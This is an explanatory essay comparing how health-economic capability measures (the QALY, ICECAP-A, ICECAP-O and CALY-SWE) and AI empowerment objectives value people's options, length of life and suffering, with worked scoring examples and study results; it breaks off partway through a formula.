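# Capability measures in health economics and empowerment objectives for AI: how each values length of life and suffering

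## Measuring lives by what people are able to do

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people's lives go by what they are really able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed it in *Equality of What?* (1979) as an alternative to two older measures, the resources people have and the satisfaction they feel. Health economists later drew on it because they need a measure of benefit to compare with the cost of a treatment or service. More recently, a few AI researchers have drawn on it to specify what an AI system should aim at when nobody can tell it exactly what people want.

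### Sen's case against resources and satisfaction

In his lecture, Sen asks what a society should equalize if it cares about equality. Much of his argument relies on one case, a disabled man who gets less out of any given income than other people do. Utilitarians want the largest possible total of utility (satisfaction, or the fulfilment of desires), so they direct money to wherever it adds the most. Suppose the man gets half as much utility as his neighbour from every level of income. Sen gives no figures, but if utility grows with the square root of income, a utilitarian dividing £100 between the two would give £20 to the disabled man and £80 to the neighbour. The disabled man is then worse off in two ways, because he has less money and also gets less utility from any given income.

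The leading alternative at the time came from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a person's position by "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. By this measure, a disabled man with the same primary goods as everyone else has no claim based on his disability. Sen thought this was a kind of fetishism about goods, because people differ widely in what they can do with the same goods. Health, climate, working conditions and body size all affect how much a person needs.

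One could instead try to equalize people's total utility. This does favour the disabled man, as long as he is unhappy. Sen then supposes that the man is cheerful, perhaps because he has a sunny temperament or has learned to expect little. He no longer has a shortfall in utility, so he loses his claim to help, although he still cannot get about. Sen argues that if society still owes him help, it must be because of what he is unable to do. Sen calls abilities of this kind "basic capabilities". They include moving about, meeting one's nutritional needs, having clothes and shelter, and taking part in the life of the community.

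The example of the cheerful man is fairly realistic, because people who live in deprivation may lower their expectations in order to cope, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), which cites Sen's own later research. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns makes the objection more bluntly, arguing that the contentment of a slave or an oppressed housewife does not show that they lead good lives.

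Sen's argument allows for feelings. He criticizes Rawls for ignoring people's "joys and sufferings", and he would accept a measure that counted pleasure alongside facts such as whether a person is hungry, cold or oppressed. He gives no formula for such a measure, and he concedes that combining several capabilities into one index is a serious problem and that the weights will depend on the society. He also leaves open whether to equalize the index, give priority to the people who score lowest, or add up the scores. Anyone who wants to turn capability into a number has to settle these questions with little guidance from him.

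### Functioning and capability

The capability approach distinguishes functionings from capabilities. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, being educated or travelling. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it up. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has the legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. Conversion factors are the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine whether a person can turn a right or a resource into something she can actually do.

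Sen's standard example compares a person who fasts with a person who starves (Mitchell, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2017, *Are Quality-Adjusted Life Years a Good Proxy Measure of Individual Capabilities?*). Both are short of food, so their functioning is much the same, but their capabilities differ because the person who fasts could eat. *An initiative to develop capability-adjusted life years in Sweden (CALY-SWE)* (Meili, Månsdotter and colleagues, 2022) gives the more everyday example of a person who chooses to retire and a person whose employer forces her to. A survey that recorded only whether people eat or work would miss the difference in both cases. But a measure of capability alone would give the person who fasts the top score for nourishment, no matter how hungry he feels.

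Philosophers disagree about which abilities should count. Some would reserve the word "capability" for things people have reason to value. Others prefer a neutral definition, which includes the ability to pollute, to kill, or to choose between two equally good brands of washing liquid. With the neutral definition, nobody has to decide which abilities are worthwhile before describing what people can do. But on a measure based directly on it, a person would score higher for having a second washing liquid to choose from, and perhaps for having the means to harm a neighbour, unless some abilities were given less weight or excluded.

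### Welfarism, extra-welfarism and the QALY

Health economists came to these ideas through a dispute over what counts as a benefit. Welfarism is the view that one can judge a state of affairs entirely by the utility individuals have in it. *Welfarism vs. extra-welfarism* (Brouwer, Culyer and colleagues, 2008) describes it as one of four tenets of mainstream welfare economics. The other three are that people rationally choose what they prefer, that they are the best judges of what is good for them, and that only outcomes matter.

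In practice, this tradition uses cost-benefit analysis. An analyst asks the people who would gain from a policy how much they would pay for it, asks the people who would lose how much compensation they would need, and compares the totals. A drawback in health care is that rich people can offer more than poor people for the same relief.

Extra-welfarism is the view that benefit may include things other than individual utility, such as health or capability. According to Brouwer and colleagues, it differs from welfarism in which outcomes count, who values them, how analysts weight them, and whether one person's gain may be compared with another's. For instance, an extra-welfarist can use the general public's values instead of the patient's, or give more weight to people in greater need.

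Welfarists reply that if something matters to people, they can assign it a utility, so adding it again as an "extra" risks counting it twice. This argument works for anything people prefer, but not for Sen's cheerful man, whose preferences don't reflect any loss.

The health economist Anthony Culyer drew on the capability approach when he developed extra-welfarism. As Coast, Smith and Lorgelly (2008), in *Welfarism, extra-welfarism and capability*, explain, his work then supplied a theoretical basis for the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, and the UK's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) accepted this perspective as the basis for its evaluations. The QALY multiplies time by a value for health, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead:

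QALYs = health value × years, so that ten years at a health value of 0.7 give 0.7 × 10 = 7 QALYs.

If a person's health changes, the analyst multiplies the health value by the length of time for each period and adds the results. A treatment that raises someone's health value from 0.7 to 0.9 for ten years therefore yields 2 QALYs, the same as one that adds two years in full health. The health value usually comes from a short questionnaire. The EQ-5D, one of the most common, asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Researchers then convert the answers into a single value, using weights that reflect the preferences of a sample of the population.

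The QALY is thus a hybrid, because it sets aside the patient's own utility as the final test but still takes its weights from public preferences. It is also narrower than the theory behind it. Culyer cautioned against discarding any outcome, including utility, but in practice economists mostly maximize only health. The critique in *Maximisation in extra-welfarism* starts from this mismatch between theory and practice.

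### Why some economists wanted to measure capability directly

Coast and colleagues argue that Culyer's version does not apply the capability approach directly. It looks at functioning (how healthy people are), whereas Sen looked at what they are able to do, and it keeps the utilitarian habit of maximizing a total. Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013) raise a practical objection in *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument*. A measure of the patient's health captures little of the benefit from public health programmes, services that combine health and social care, and treatments that also affect carers and families.

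Meili and colleagues describe the same difficulty in Sweden, where municipalities run schools and elderly care, so a unit that measures only health is of little use to them. They also discuss a British strategy from 1999 that aimed to reduce health inequalities by raising minimum wages, benefits and pensions and spending more on education and housing. The inequalities persisted, and public health researchers judged the strategy a failure. But better housing and schooling may have been worth the money even without reducing health inequalities, and Meili and colleagues know of no study that has checked whether they were.

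Richard Cookson, and separately Han Bleichrodt and John Quiggin, took Sen's ideas seriously but did not want a new measure. They defended the QALY as the best available stand-in for a person's wider set of capabilities. Their position has some merit, because the EQ-5D already covers several functionings, and a person who can walk, wash and work without pain will usually have many other options.

Mitchell and colleagues put the claim to an empirical test. They used survey data from 5,240 people in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, some of them healthy and the rest with one of seven conditions. Each respondent had completed the ICECAP-A, a five-question measure of capability, along with six health questionnaires of the kind that analysts use to calculate QALYs. If the QALY were a good stand-in, the health scores should largely predict the capability scores. On average they accounted for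 less than half of the variation, even with the respondents' condition and background in the model. The averages for two of the conditions show what this means in practice:

| Group | EQ-5D (health) | ICECAP-A (capability) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.941 | 0.893 |
| Arthritis | 0.731 | 0.810 |
| Depression | 0.702 | 0.637 |

The EQ-5D places arthritis and depression almost level, while on the ICECAP-A the people with depression are far worse off. (The two scales have different zero points, so one should read down the columns and not across them.)

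These results are good evidence that the usual health questionnaires miss something, but weaker evidence that what they miss is the freedom to choose. The ICECAP-A has no direct question about physical health, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in subject matter. Consistent with this, the AQoL-8D, the health questionnaire with the strongest psychological emphasis, correlated more strongly with the ICECAP-A (0.80) than the EQ-5D did (0.61).

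### An AI objective for people whose goals are unknown

Designers of AI systems face a related choice when they set the objective of a system that is supposed to help people. The obvious candidate is giving people what they want, which requires the system to find out what that is. In "assistance games", a framework that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, the system starts out uncertain about a person's utility function and learns about it through interaction. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that this framework assumes a true utility function that the system could in principle identify. They cite research suggesting that people's goals change, that observers cannot reliably identify them, and that predictions about them will always be uncertain.

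Heitzig and Potham's alternative is to reward the system for what people are able to bring about, whatever that may be. A household robot that cannot tell whether its owner wants to go out or stay in can still fix the broken lift, which leaves her free to do either. Such objectives are called empowerment objectives, after a measure of "empowerment" that Alexander Klyubin and colleagues devised in 2005. The system still needs a good deal of information, including how the world responds to actions and how people would behave if they had a given goal, but not which goal they actually have. Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis is that an objective like this could make AI systems both safe and useful. So far they have supported it with mathematical proofs and simple models, but no experiments on real people.

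Heitzig and Potham write that the capability approach inspired their measure. They cite Sen's book *Development as Freedom* and call for a debate in AI ethics like the one between traditional welfare theorists and defenders of capability. Their argument differs from Sen's, though. Sen argues on moral grounds that even perfect knowledge of how satisfied the disabled man feels would be the wrong basis for deciding what others owe him. Heitzig and Potham are mainly concerned with what a machine can find out, and they are open to a middle course in which the system gradually forms beliefs about people's goals and gives more weight to the likelier ones. They also avoid any list of fundamental capabilities, arguing that such lists are hard to compile and require the AI to understand meaning deeply. Their measure is therefore close to the neutral definition of capability, whereas the health economists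 chose a handful of abilities and asked the public how much each one matters.

### Longer lives and painful lives

Any such measure must include a value for additional years of life and a way to account for pain. In the QALY, each additional year adds its health value, and pain lowers that value because the questionnaire includes pain. Neither rule automatically carries over when capability replaces health.

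A capability score describes a person at one moment, so someone with forty years to live and someone with a month can have the same score. Economists who want the score to reflect length of life have to decide whether to multiply it by time and what score to assign after death. Designers of empowerment objectives face similar decisions, because the system will weigh a person's options today against her options in later years.

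Sen's cheerful man has lost an ability but does not suffer for it. A woman in constant pain who can still work, travel and see her friends is the reverse case. Her QALY score falls because of the pain itself. A capability measure counts the pain only if it reduces what she is able to do, or if relief from pain is one of the abilities on the list. Under an empowerment objective, the pain counts only to the extent that it keeps her from achieving some goal she might have, which could include being free of pain.

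## How the ICECAP and CALY questionnaires turn answers into a score

The health economist Hareth Al-Janabi and colleagues developed the ICECAP-A, the capability measure that Mitchell and colleagues compared with the health questionnaires, by asking 36 members of the British public what was important in their lives. They drew five attributes from the answers: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. They then did 18 more interviews to find suitable wording, according to *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*.

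Mitchell and colleagues describe what the interviewees meant by each of the five attributes. Stability is continuity in friendships, work and location. Attachment covers love, support and social contact. Autonomy is being one's own person and not a liability to others. Achievement is moving forward in life and reaching one's goals, and enjoyment is everyday pleasure. The interviews also showed that poor health is a major obstacle to attaining these five.

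Each attribute has one question with four possible answers. *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* explains that the answers use phrases such as "I am able to" and "I can have" to draw out capability instead of functioning. For autonomy, the answers are being able to be completely independent, independent in many things, independent in a few things, or not independent at all. Analysts code the best answer as 4 and the worst as 1, so five digits describe a person's state, and there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible states.

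### Best-worst scaling

To turn five answers into one score, analysts need a value for each level of each attribute. Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013) obtained these values by interviewing 413 randomly sampled adults in Britain. They used best-worst scaling, a survey task in which people pick the best and worst features of a described life. A respondent might see a life with full independence and achievement, middling stability, and little attachment (love and friendship) or enjoyment. She might choose achievement as the best feature and attachment as the worst. Each respondent did this for 16 lives, which the researchers had selected so that the choice was rarely obvious.

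The values come from how often people make each choice. For example, respondents picked having no love, friendship or support as the worst feature twice as often as being unable to achieve anything, which suggests they regard it as the greater loss. A statistical model uses all the choices to place the 20 levels (four for each of five attributes) on a common scale. It also adjusts for some people answering less consistently than others, because erratic answers can look like weak preferences. The researchers then rescaled the results so that no capability on any attribute scores 0 and full capability on all of them scores 1.

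The task is fairly easy because nobody has to compare two whole lives. In earlier work on the version for older people, such comparisons demanded more effort from respondents and produced more unusable data. The drawback is that best-worst scaling cannot show whether the value of one attribute depends on another, for instance whether independence is worth less to someone who has no friends. The ICECAP-A score therefore simply adds up the five values:

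| Attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.191 | 0.222 |
| Attachment | −0.024 | 0.096 | 0.189 | 0.228 |
| Autonomy | 0.006 | 0.084 | 0.156 | 0.188 |
| Achievement | 0.021 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.181 |
| Enjoyment | −0.003 | 0.069 | 0.154 | 0.181 |

The University of Birmingham's *ICECAP-A* scoring guide works through the state 43211. This person feels fully settled and secure and can have quite a lot of love and friendship. She can be independent in only a few things, though, and has no capability for achievement or enjoyment. Her score is

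0.222 + 0.189 + 0.084 + 0.021 − 0.003 = 0.513.

The small negative values have no meaning on their own. They arise because the rescaling makes the five bottom levels add up to zero without making each of them zero.

Flynn, Huynh and colleagues report that attachment and stability each account for about 22% of the scale, and the other three attributes for about 18% each. These shares correspond to the attributes' values at the top level. If the shares are instead based on how far each attribute can move the score, from its lowest level to its highest, attachment accounts for about 25% and achievement for 16%. The averages combine two groups that the model found among the respondents. One group of 216 cared most about attachment, and the other, of 197, cared most about stability, with autonomy a close second.

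### Smaller gains near the top

A person at level 2 on every attribute scores 0.441, and a person at level 3 on all of them scores 0.849. Moving from level 3 to level 4 on all five attributes adds only 0.151. This step is the smallest for each attribute, although for enjoyment the largest step is from level 2 to level 3.

The pattern is stronger in the ICECAP-O, an earlier version for people aged 65 and over. It asks about attachment, security, role (doing things that make one feel valued), enjoyment and control (independence). Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008), in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*, list its values, from which one can work out the gain at each step:

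| Attribute | Level 1 to 2 | Level 2 to 3 | Level 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.147 | 0.099 | 0.021 |
| Security | 0.034 | 0.041 | 0.072 |
| Role | 0.115 | 0.050 | 0.013 |
| Enjoyment | 0.102 | 0.046 | 0.002 |
| Control | 0.159 | 0.077 | 0.025 |

A befriending scheme that takes an isolated pensioner from no love and friendship to a little would therefore gain seven times as much as one that takes her neighbour from "a lot" to "all" that he wants. Security is the exception, perhaps because of its wording. Its lowest answer is being able to think about the future only "with a lot of concern", which is bad but is not a complete absence like having no love. Its highest is having no concern, which may be a bigger improvement on "a little concern" than it sounds.

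The levels are phrases, so nobody knows whether the move from "none" to "a little" adds as much capability as the move from "a lot" to "all". The table shows only that people value the first move more. The values also don't measure views about fairness, because researchers asked respondents to compare features within a single life, not whether worse-off people should come first. In practice the scores still favour people with very little capability, because improvements at the bottom count for more.

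### The Swedish questionnaire

CALY-SWE, the Swedish questionnaire, started from a list of ten capabilities proposed by a government inquiry: time, financial situation, health, political resources, knowledge, living environment, occupation, social relations, security and housing. *Towards capability-adjusted life years in public health and social welfare* (Månsdotter, Ekman and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey in which researchers at five Swedish universities ranked the ten capabilities. The final choice came from a Delphi panel, in which participants give their views over several rounds and see anonymous summaries of one another's answers between rounds.

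Meili and colleagues invited 22 national organizations, most of them non-profit, to send one woman and one man each. Nine came to the opening meeting, and those taking part included the Red Cross, the Salvation Army and the main trade union confederation. Participants promised to act as "fair-minded people" who would consider others' interests as well as their own. In the first round they strongly agreed to keep health, social relations, financial situation and housing, and to drop education, time balance and local community. They could not agree on occupation, security and political rights. They still disagreed after a second round, so the researchers kept all three. With the panel's approval, the researchers also merged housing with financial situation, which left six capabilities.

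Only 16 people answered in the first round and 12 in the second. The two pensioners' organizations and the cancer patients' association that were invited did not reply. The resulting list of capabilities is therefore less representative of Swedish civil society than the invitations suggest. Half of the capabilities are on the list because the panel could not decide about them.

The two questionnaires also differ in purpose. CALY-SWE is for public decisions, so Meili and colleagues looked for capabilities that the state can and should influence and that vary among people in Sweden. They doubt, for example, that the state can do much for people who feel unloved, or that it should try. The ICECAP-A interviewers asked what mattered to people, whether or not a government could provide it. As a result, only the ICECAP-A includes enjoyment, and only CALY-SWE has separate questions on health, money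 and political rights.

For each capability, CALY-SWE presents a statement to which people respond "completely agree", "partially agree" or "do not agree". Six capabilities with three levels give 729 states. To value them, Meili, Mulhern and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting a value set for the Swedish Capability-Adjusted Life Years instrument (CALY-SWE)*, surveyed 1,697 people online. Respondents chose between pairs of described lives and also traded years of life against capability, which is why the lowest possible score is 0.114 and not 0. The other values are gains on top of that:

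| Capability | From "do not agree" to "partially agree" | From "partially agree" to "completely agree" |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.154 | 0.078 |
| Social relations | 0.108 | 0.091 |
| Finances and housing | 0.122 | 0.040 |
| Occupation | 0.073 | 0.021 |
| Security | 0.085 | 0.031 |
| Political and civil rights | 0.065 | 0.021 |

A person who partially agrees with all six statements scores 0.114 plus the values in the first column, or about 0.72. The first step is again worth more than the second, except for social relations, where the two are nearly equal. This is some evidence that the pattern in the ICECAP values does not depend on best-worst scaling or on British respondents.

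The Swedish values come from rougher data, however. As a check, each respondent chose between two lives that were identical except that one had better social relations, and 17% picked the worse one. The researchers discarded the time trade-off answers of the least consistent fifth of respondents. About 90% of the sample were born in Sweden, compared with 77% of the population, and people with higher education were overrepresented.

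### Validity and reliability

Researchers check these scores indirectly, because there is no independent measure of a person's capability to compare them with. They test whether the scores relate to other facts in the expected way (construct validity), whether people find the questions relevant (content validity), and whether the same person gives similar answers when asked twice (reliability).

The ICECAP-O does well on the first test. *ICECAP-O, the current state of play* (Proud, McLoughlin and Kinghorn, 2019) reviewed 25 studies of how well the questionnaire measures what it should. Scores generally rose with physical independence, mental health and well-being, as the studies had predicted. The evidence on relevance was more mixed. Patients in a hip fracture trial thought the questions were unimportant or irrelevant to the trial, and some people having a joint replaced wondered why anyone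 would ask them about love and friendship. They were thinking about their operation rather than their whole lives, so their confusion is stronger evidence that the questionnaire needs explaining than that it lists the wrong attributes. Only two of the 25 studies had looked at reliability.

Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues (2014) gave people the ICECAP-A twice, two weeks apart, in *Test–retest reliability of capability measurement in the UK general population*. Their answers were moderately consistent, but somewhat less so than their answers to the EQ-5D health questionnaire. The researchers suggest this may be because some of the capability questions concern social life. *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure* used interviews with 418 British adults. ICECAP-A scores differed as expected between people in better and worse health and between socioeconomic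 groups, but did not distinguish people in deprived areas from those in better-off ones. The scores were also slightly more closely related to how free people felt than measures of health and happiness were.

The values may not apply in other countries. Flynn, Huynh and colleagues advise researchers elsewhere to estimate their own, but not all do. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases*, a national survey in China, used a version of the ICECAP-A with "kindness" in place of "love/friendship" and scored the answers with the British value set because no Chinese one existed. Its attachment scores therefore weight Chinese answers about kindness by how much people in Britain value love and friendship.

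CALY-SWE did not have values until 2023. In *Fler Goda år om vi satsar på kostnadseffektivitet inom social välfärd* (2025), its developers report that they have since mapped capability-related quality of life in the Swedish population and that several projects are under way to extend and apply the measure.

### Whether people report what they can do

One objection to these questionnaires is that people may ignore the words "able to" and describe the life they actually lead. If so, the scores measure functioning rather than capability. Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues investigated this in *Can capabilities be self-reported?* (2013) by asking 34 people to think aloud as they completed the ICECAP-A and the EQ-5D.

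Several participants clearly saw the difference between what they could do and what they did. One said he could be independent in many things but was probably independent in only a few. A woman who gave the top answer for love and friendship later said she was "a bit picky and choosy" about company. Others were confused, especially by the question on attachment. One participant said, "I don't really understand what the word can is doing in this question," and then answered according to how much love and support he had.

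The researchers found clear mistakes in only 3.5% of answers to the ICECAP-A and 5.9% of answers to the EQ-5D. But participants struggled before reaching a suitable answer more often on the ICECAP-A (5.9%) than on the EQ-5D (1.5%).

Al‐Janabi (2017), in *Do capability and functioning differ?*, tried to measure the gap between capability and functioning directly. He rewrote the ICECAP-A so that people reported both what they were able to do and what they did, and analysed the answers of 943 people. Capability exceeded functioning in 12% of the paired answers and equalled it in 86%. In the remaining 2%, people reported doing more than they were able to do, which is contradictory. About a third of those who answered every question reported a gap on at least one attribute. Gaps were most common for achievement (17%) and least common for attachment (8%), and nearly all were one level wide.

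These results show that many people can tell the two apart when a questionnaire puts them side by side, but not that they do so on the normal ICECAP-A, which doesn't prompt them to. The sample was also unusual because it consisted of relatives of people who had had meningitis. Three-quarters were women and nearly half had a degree, and people with degrees were more likely to report a gap.

Some of the 86% of answers that matched may have come from respondents who missed the distinction, but for other respondents capability and functioning may really have coincided. It is hard to imagine someone who could feel settled and secure but chooses not to. Al-Janabi moved the stability question from first place because he expected people to find the difference hard to see in that question. The choice of question can still matter when most answers match. In his data, capability varied more with education,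 while functioning varied more with health. If that holds elsewhere, a government using capability scores might give higher priority to less educated people, and one using functioning scores might give higher priority to people in poor health.

The objection is partly correct for CALY-SWE, and deliberately so. Meili and colleagues concede that their occupation question is "rather about a function", because it asks whether people have mostly had an occupation they were happy with. They argue that because everyone in a welfare state shares its benefits, having a job is morally different from being able to work and choosing not to. This is a reasonable position, but it departs from Sen, for whom the point of measuring capability is to leave that choice to the person.

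### Capabilities as menus

Han Bleichrodt and John Quiggin, who defended the QALY on capability grounds, treat a person's capabilities as a menu of all the combinations of functionings open to her, from which she picks one. If she picks the best combination, and a menu is worth as much as the best thing on it, then her functioning already shows the value of her capabilities, and a survey doesn't need to ask about the options she turned down. An economist who accepts both assumptions need not worry that 86% of the answers matched.

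However, the second assumption, that only the best option counts, gives no value to having other options. In Sen's example, the person who fasts would score no higher for being able to eat.

One weakness of the questionnaires is that they do not record which combinations are on a person's menu. Suppose a woman can have either a demanding career or plenty of time with her family, but not both. She can truthfully say that she is able to achieve a great deal and that she can have a lot of love and friendship. The ICECAP-A then gives her the same score as someone who can have both at once. The value set cannot correct for this because it values each attribute separately. Asking about combinations would solve the problem in principle, but there are 1,024 possible states, so the questionnaire would no longer be short.

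### Whether people adapt to having little

Another problem is that people who have learned to expect little, like Sen's cheerful disabled man, may overstate what they can do. Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues give this as one reason to doubt self-reports of capability, and adaptation was a theme in their interviews.

The wording of the answers affects how much a score depends on what the person wants. In the ICECAP-O, the top answer for attachment is being able to have "all of the love and friendship that I want". An isolated widower who has stopped wanting company can truthfully choose it. The top answer in the ICECAP-A is being able to have "a lot" of love, friendship and support. What counts as "a lot" is still a matter of opinion, but the answer doesn't refer to what the person wants.

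A common reply to the objection is that the values come from the general public, not from the person answering. This protects the weights to some extent, since people who have adapted are only part of the sample. But Flynn, Huynh and colleagues found that lonelier respondents gave less weight to attachment and more to stability and autonomy. They may have adapted to being alone, or people who care less for company may be more likely to end up alone. A single survey cannot distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers recommend that future studies include extra people with low capability. Public values also don't correct the answers themselves, so if the widower ticks the top box, he still receives the top value.

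Himmler, van Exel and Brouwer (2020), in *Happy with Your Capabilities?*, estimated weights in another way, by calculating how much each drop in capability lowered people's satisfaction with their own lives. They used surveys of 516 people aged 70 and over and 1,373 younger adults in the UK. They found that losing independence in old age had a larger weight on their scale than in the ICECAP-O value set. Being independent in only a few things, instead of completely, lowered the score by 0.209 on their scale and 0.102 in the value set. Having "a lot" of the enjoyment one wants instead of "all" of it lowered the score by 0.083 on their scale and only 0.002 in the value set. The result for independence differs from research on health, where weights based on life satisfaction usually give physical impairments less importance than the public does, probably because patients adapt to them.

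This is evidence that the public may underestimate some losses, but it does not resolve Sen's worry. A person who has adapted may overstate both her capability and her satisfaction, so the two would still match. In both of the study's surveys, answers to the five capability questions alone accounted for about 63% of the variation in life satisfaction. This could be because real opportunities make people satisfied with their lives, or because contented people rate their opportunities generously. ICECAP-A scores also did not differ between deprived and better-off areas. People in deprived areas may have adapted, or the area may be a poor guide to its residents' circumstances.

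Suppose Sen's cheerful man reports that he can be independent in only a few things, but is so contented that he gives the top answer to the other four questions. His ICECAP-A score is 0.222 + 0.228 + 0.084 + 0.181 + 0.181 = 0.896. His loss of independence lowers his score, but it is still about the same as the average of 0.893 for healthy people in the survey by Mitchell and colleagues.

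## How AI empowerment objectives score a person's options

The ICECAP-A and CALY-SWE depend on people answering questions about their lives. A robot choosing between actions cannot rely on a questionnaire, because it needs a score for each situation it could bring about, including situations nobody has been in yet. An empowerment objective calculates that score from a model of how the world responds to what people do. Researchers disagree about whether to count everything a person could influence, the influence she has when she behaves as usual, or the goals she could reach.

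### Channel-capacity empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues took their measure from the theory of communication, where the capacity of a channel is the most information that a sender can get through it. In their version, the message is a sequence of actions, and what arrives at the other end is the state of the world a set number of steps later. For a single action, Heitzig and Potham write it as

empowerment = max I(a; s′).

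Here a is the action, s′ is the state that follows, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the state. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the person might choose her actions.

Suppose a lift has eight buttons, and each one reliably takes the passenger to a different floor. An observer who doesn't know which button she pressed needs three yes-or-no questions to find out where she went, while one who knows needs none, so her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In general, k options that reliably lead to different outcomes give log₂ k bits. Each doubling of the options therefore adds one bit, and a single unavoidable outcome gives 0. Unreliability lowers the score, so two buttons that each go to the other's floor 10% of the time give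 0.53 bits instead of 1.

The formula doesn't include what the passenger wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give an example of how this can go wrong. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot decides which of her controls work. The robot can connect her to a board of seven switches that don't affect her goals. At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The robot can instead disable the board and let her reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes channel capacity gives her the switches, and she achieves none of her goals.

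The example is artificial, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that the problem is general, because people's goals are few and coarse compared with the detail of the world. One remedy is to measure influence over only selected features. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes how a "sensor" can pick out the part of the future state that an agent wants to control. But someone then has to decide which features matter, and avoiding that decision was much of the appeal of empowerment.

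### Influence under the person's actual behaviour

Channel capacity is also hard to compute, because it involves a search over every way of acting. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) avoids this search by using "effective empowerment", the mutual information between a person's current action and the state at some random later time, given how she actually behaves. The assistant tries to maximize the sum of these terms over time, with later terms counting for less.

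Suppose the passenger uses only two of the eight buttons, each half the time. Channel capacity is still 3 bits, but her effective empowerment for one press is 1 bit. If she always presses the same button, it is 0. Effective empowerment is therefore further from capability, and closer to functioning, than channel capacity is. She could press the unused buttons, but they add nothing to her score, just as the ability to eat would add nothing to the score of a person who always fasts.

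Oddly, someone who knows what she wants and always acts on it may also score lower than someone who presses buttons at random. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the related point that maximizing this kind of information requires randomness, which people tend to avoid when they pursue a goal.

Myers and colleagues defend their measure with a theorem. They assume that the rewards people might seek cover all possible states evenly and that every state is reachable. If the assistant also looks far enough ahead, the average reward a person obtains is at least a constant times the square root of her effective empowerment. Raising effective empowerment therefore raises this guaranteed minimum. Even coverage is a strong assumption, because it treats being stuck in a lift as just as likely a goal as being at home.

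They tested the method on simulated people. In one task, the assistant moved blocks out of the way of a person trying to reach a square on a grid. With two blocks, it eventually did about as well as an older method by Yuqing Du and colleagues, which estimates empowerment from how widely random behaviour spreads. With more blocks, it did much better, and the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The other task was Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes in an awkward kitchen. The average rewards were:

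| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Older empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The empowering assistant did best in all three kitchens, but the assistants it was compared with were weak. The one that tried to infer what the person wanted did about as well as a random assistant in two kitchens and far worse in the third. The results therefore do not show that empowerment beats an assistant that infers a person's goals well.

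### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a coding assistant built on a language model. Such assistants often write a long block of code based on a wrong guess about what the programmer intended, and she then has to repair it. Writing code that is easy to predict gives her little influence over the result, so the assistant may as well write it for her. It should stop where the code becomes hard to predict, because she probably has a decision to make there.

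For training data, Ellis and colleagues took 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution, and cut the solutions off at random points. A language model estimated how likely each possible length of continuation was, and the assistant learned to suggest the longest one whose probability stayed above a threshold. The method required no human ratings and no guess about the programmer's aim.

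Eighteen people then used the assistant for 15 minutes and an untrained version for another 15, without knowing which was which. The untrained version could suggest at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Of the participants, 78% preferred the empowering assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and deleted less of what they had accepted. 61% found its suggestions more relevant, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). In a separate test on 554 problems, with a second language model acting as the programmer, the best-known of the trained assistants, based on Llama-3.1-8B, succeeded more than twice as often as the strongest alternative.

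This is rare evidence from real people, but it supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The training rule favours predictable text and never counts the programmer's options. It relates to empowerment because, under some assumptions, the unpredictability of the next piece of text is a rough upper limit on the effective empowerment of writing it. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions than the untrained version (about 208 per person against 333), and its suggestions were about half as long, so participants may simply have liked having fewer interruptions.

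### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham return to measuring what a person could do, but count goals instead of influence. A goal is a set of states in which she would have what she wants, such as all the states in which she is at home. For each goal, they define her goal-attainment capability, C, as the probability that she would reach the goal if she pursued it, reduced for delay. If the goal already holds, C is 1. Otherwise, it is the average value of C at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor γₕ between 0 and 1. If γₕ is 0.9 and she has an 80% chance of getting home in exactly two steps, and no chance at any other step, then C = 0.9² × 0.8 = 0.648.

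Her individual power, I, combines the capabilities for all her possible goals:

I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …).

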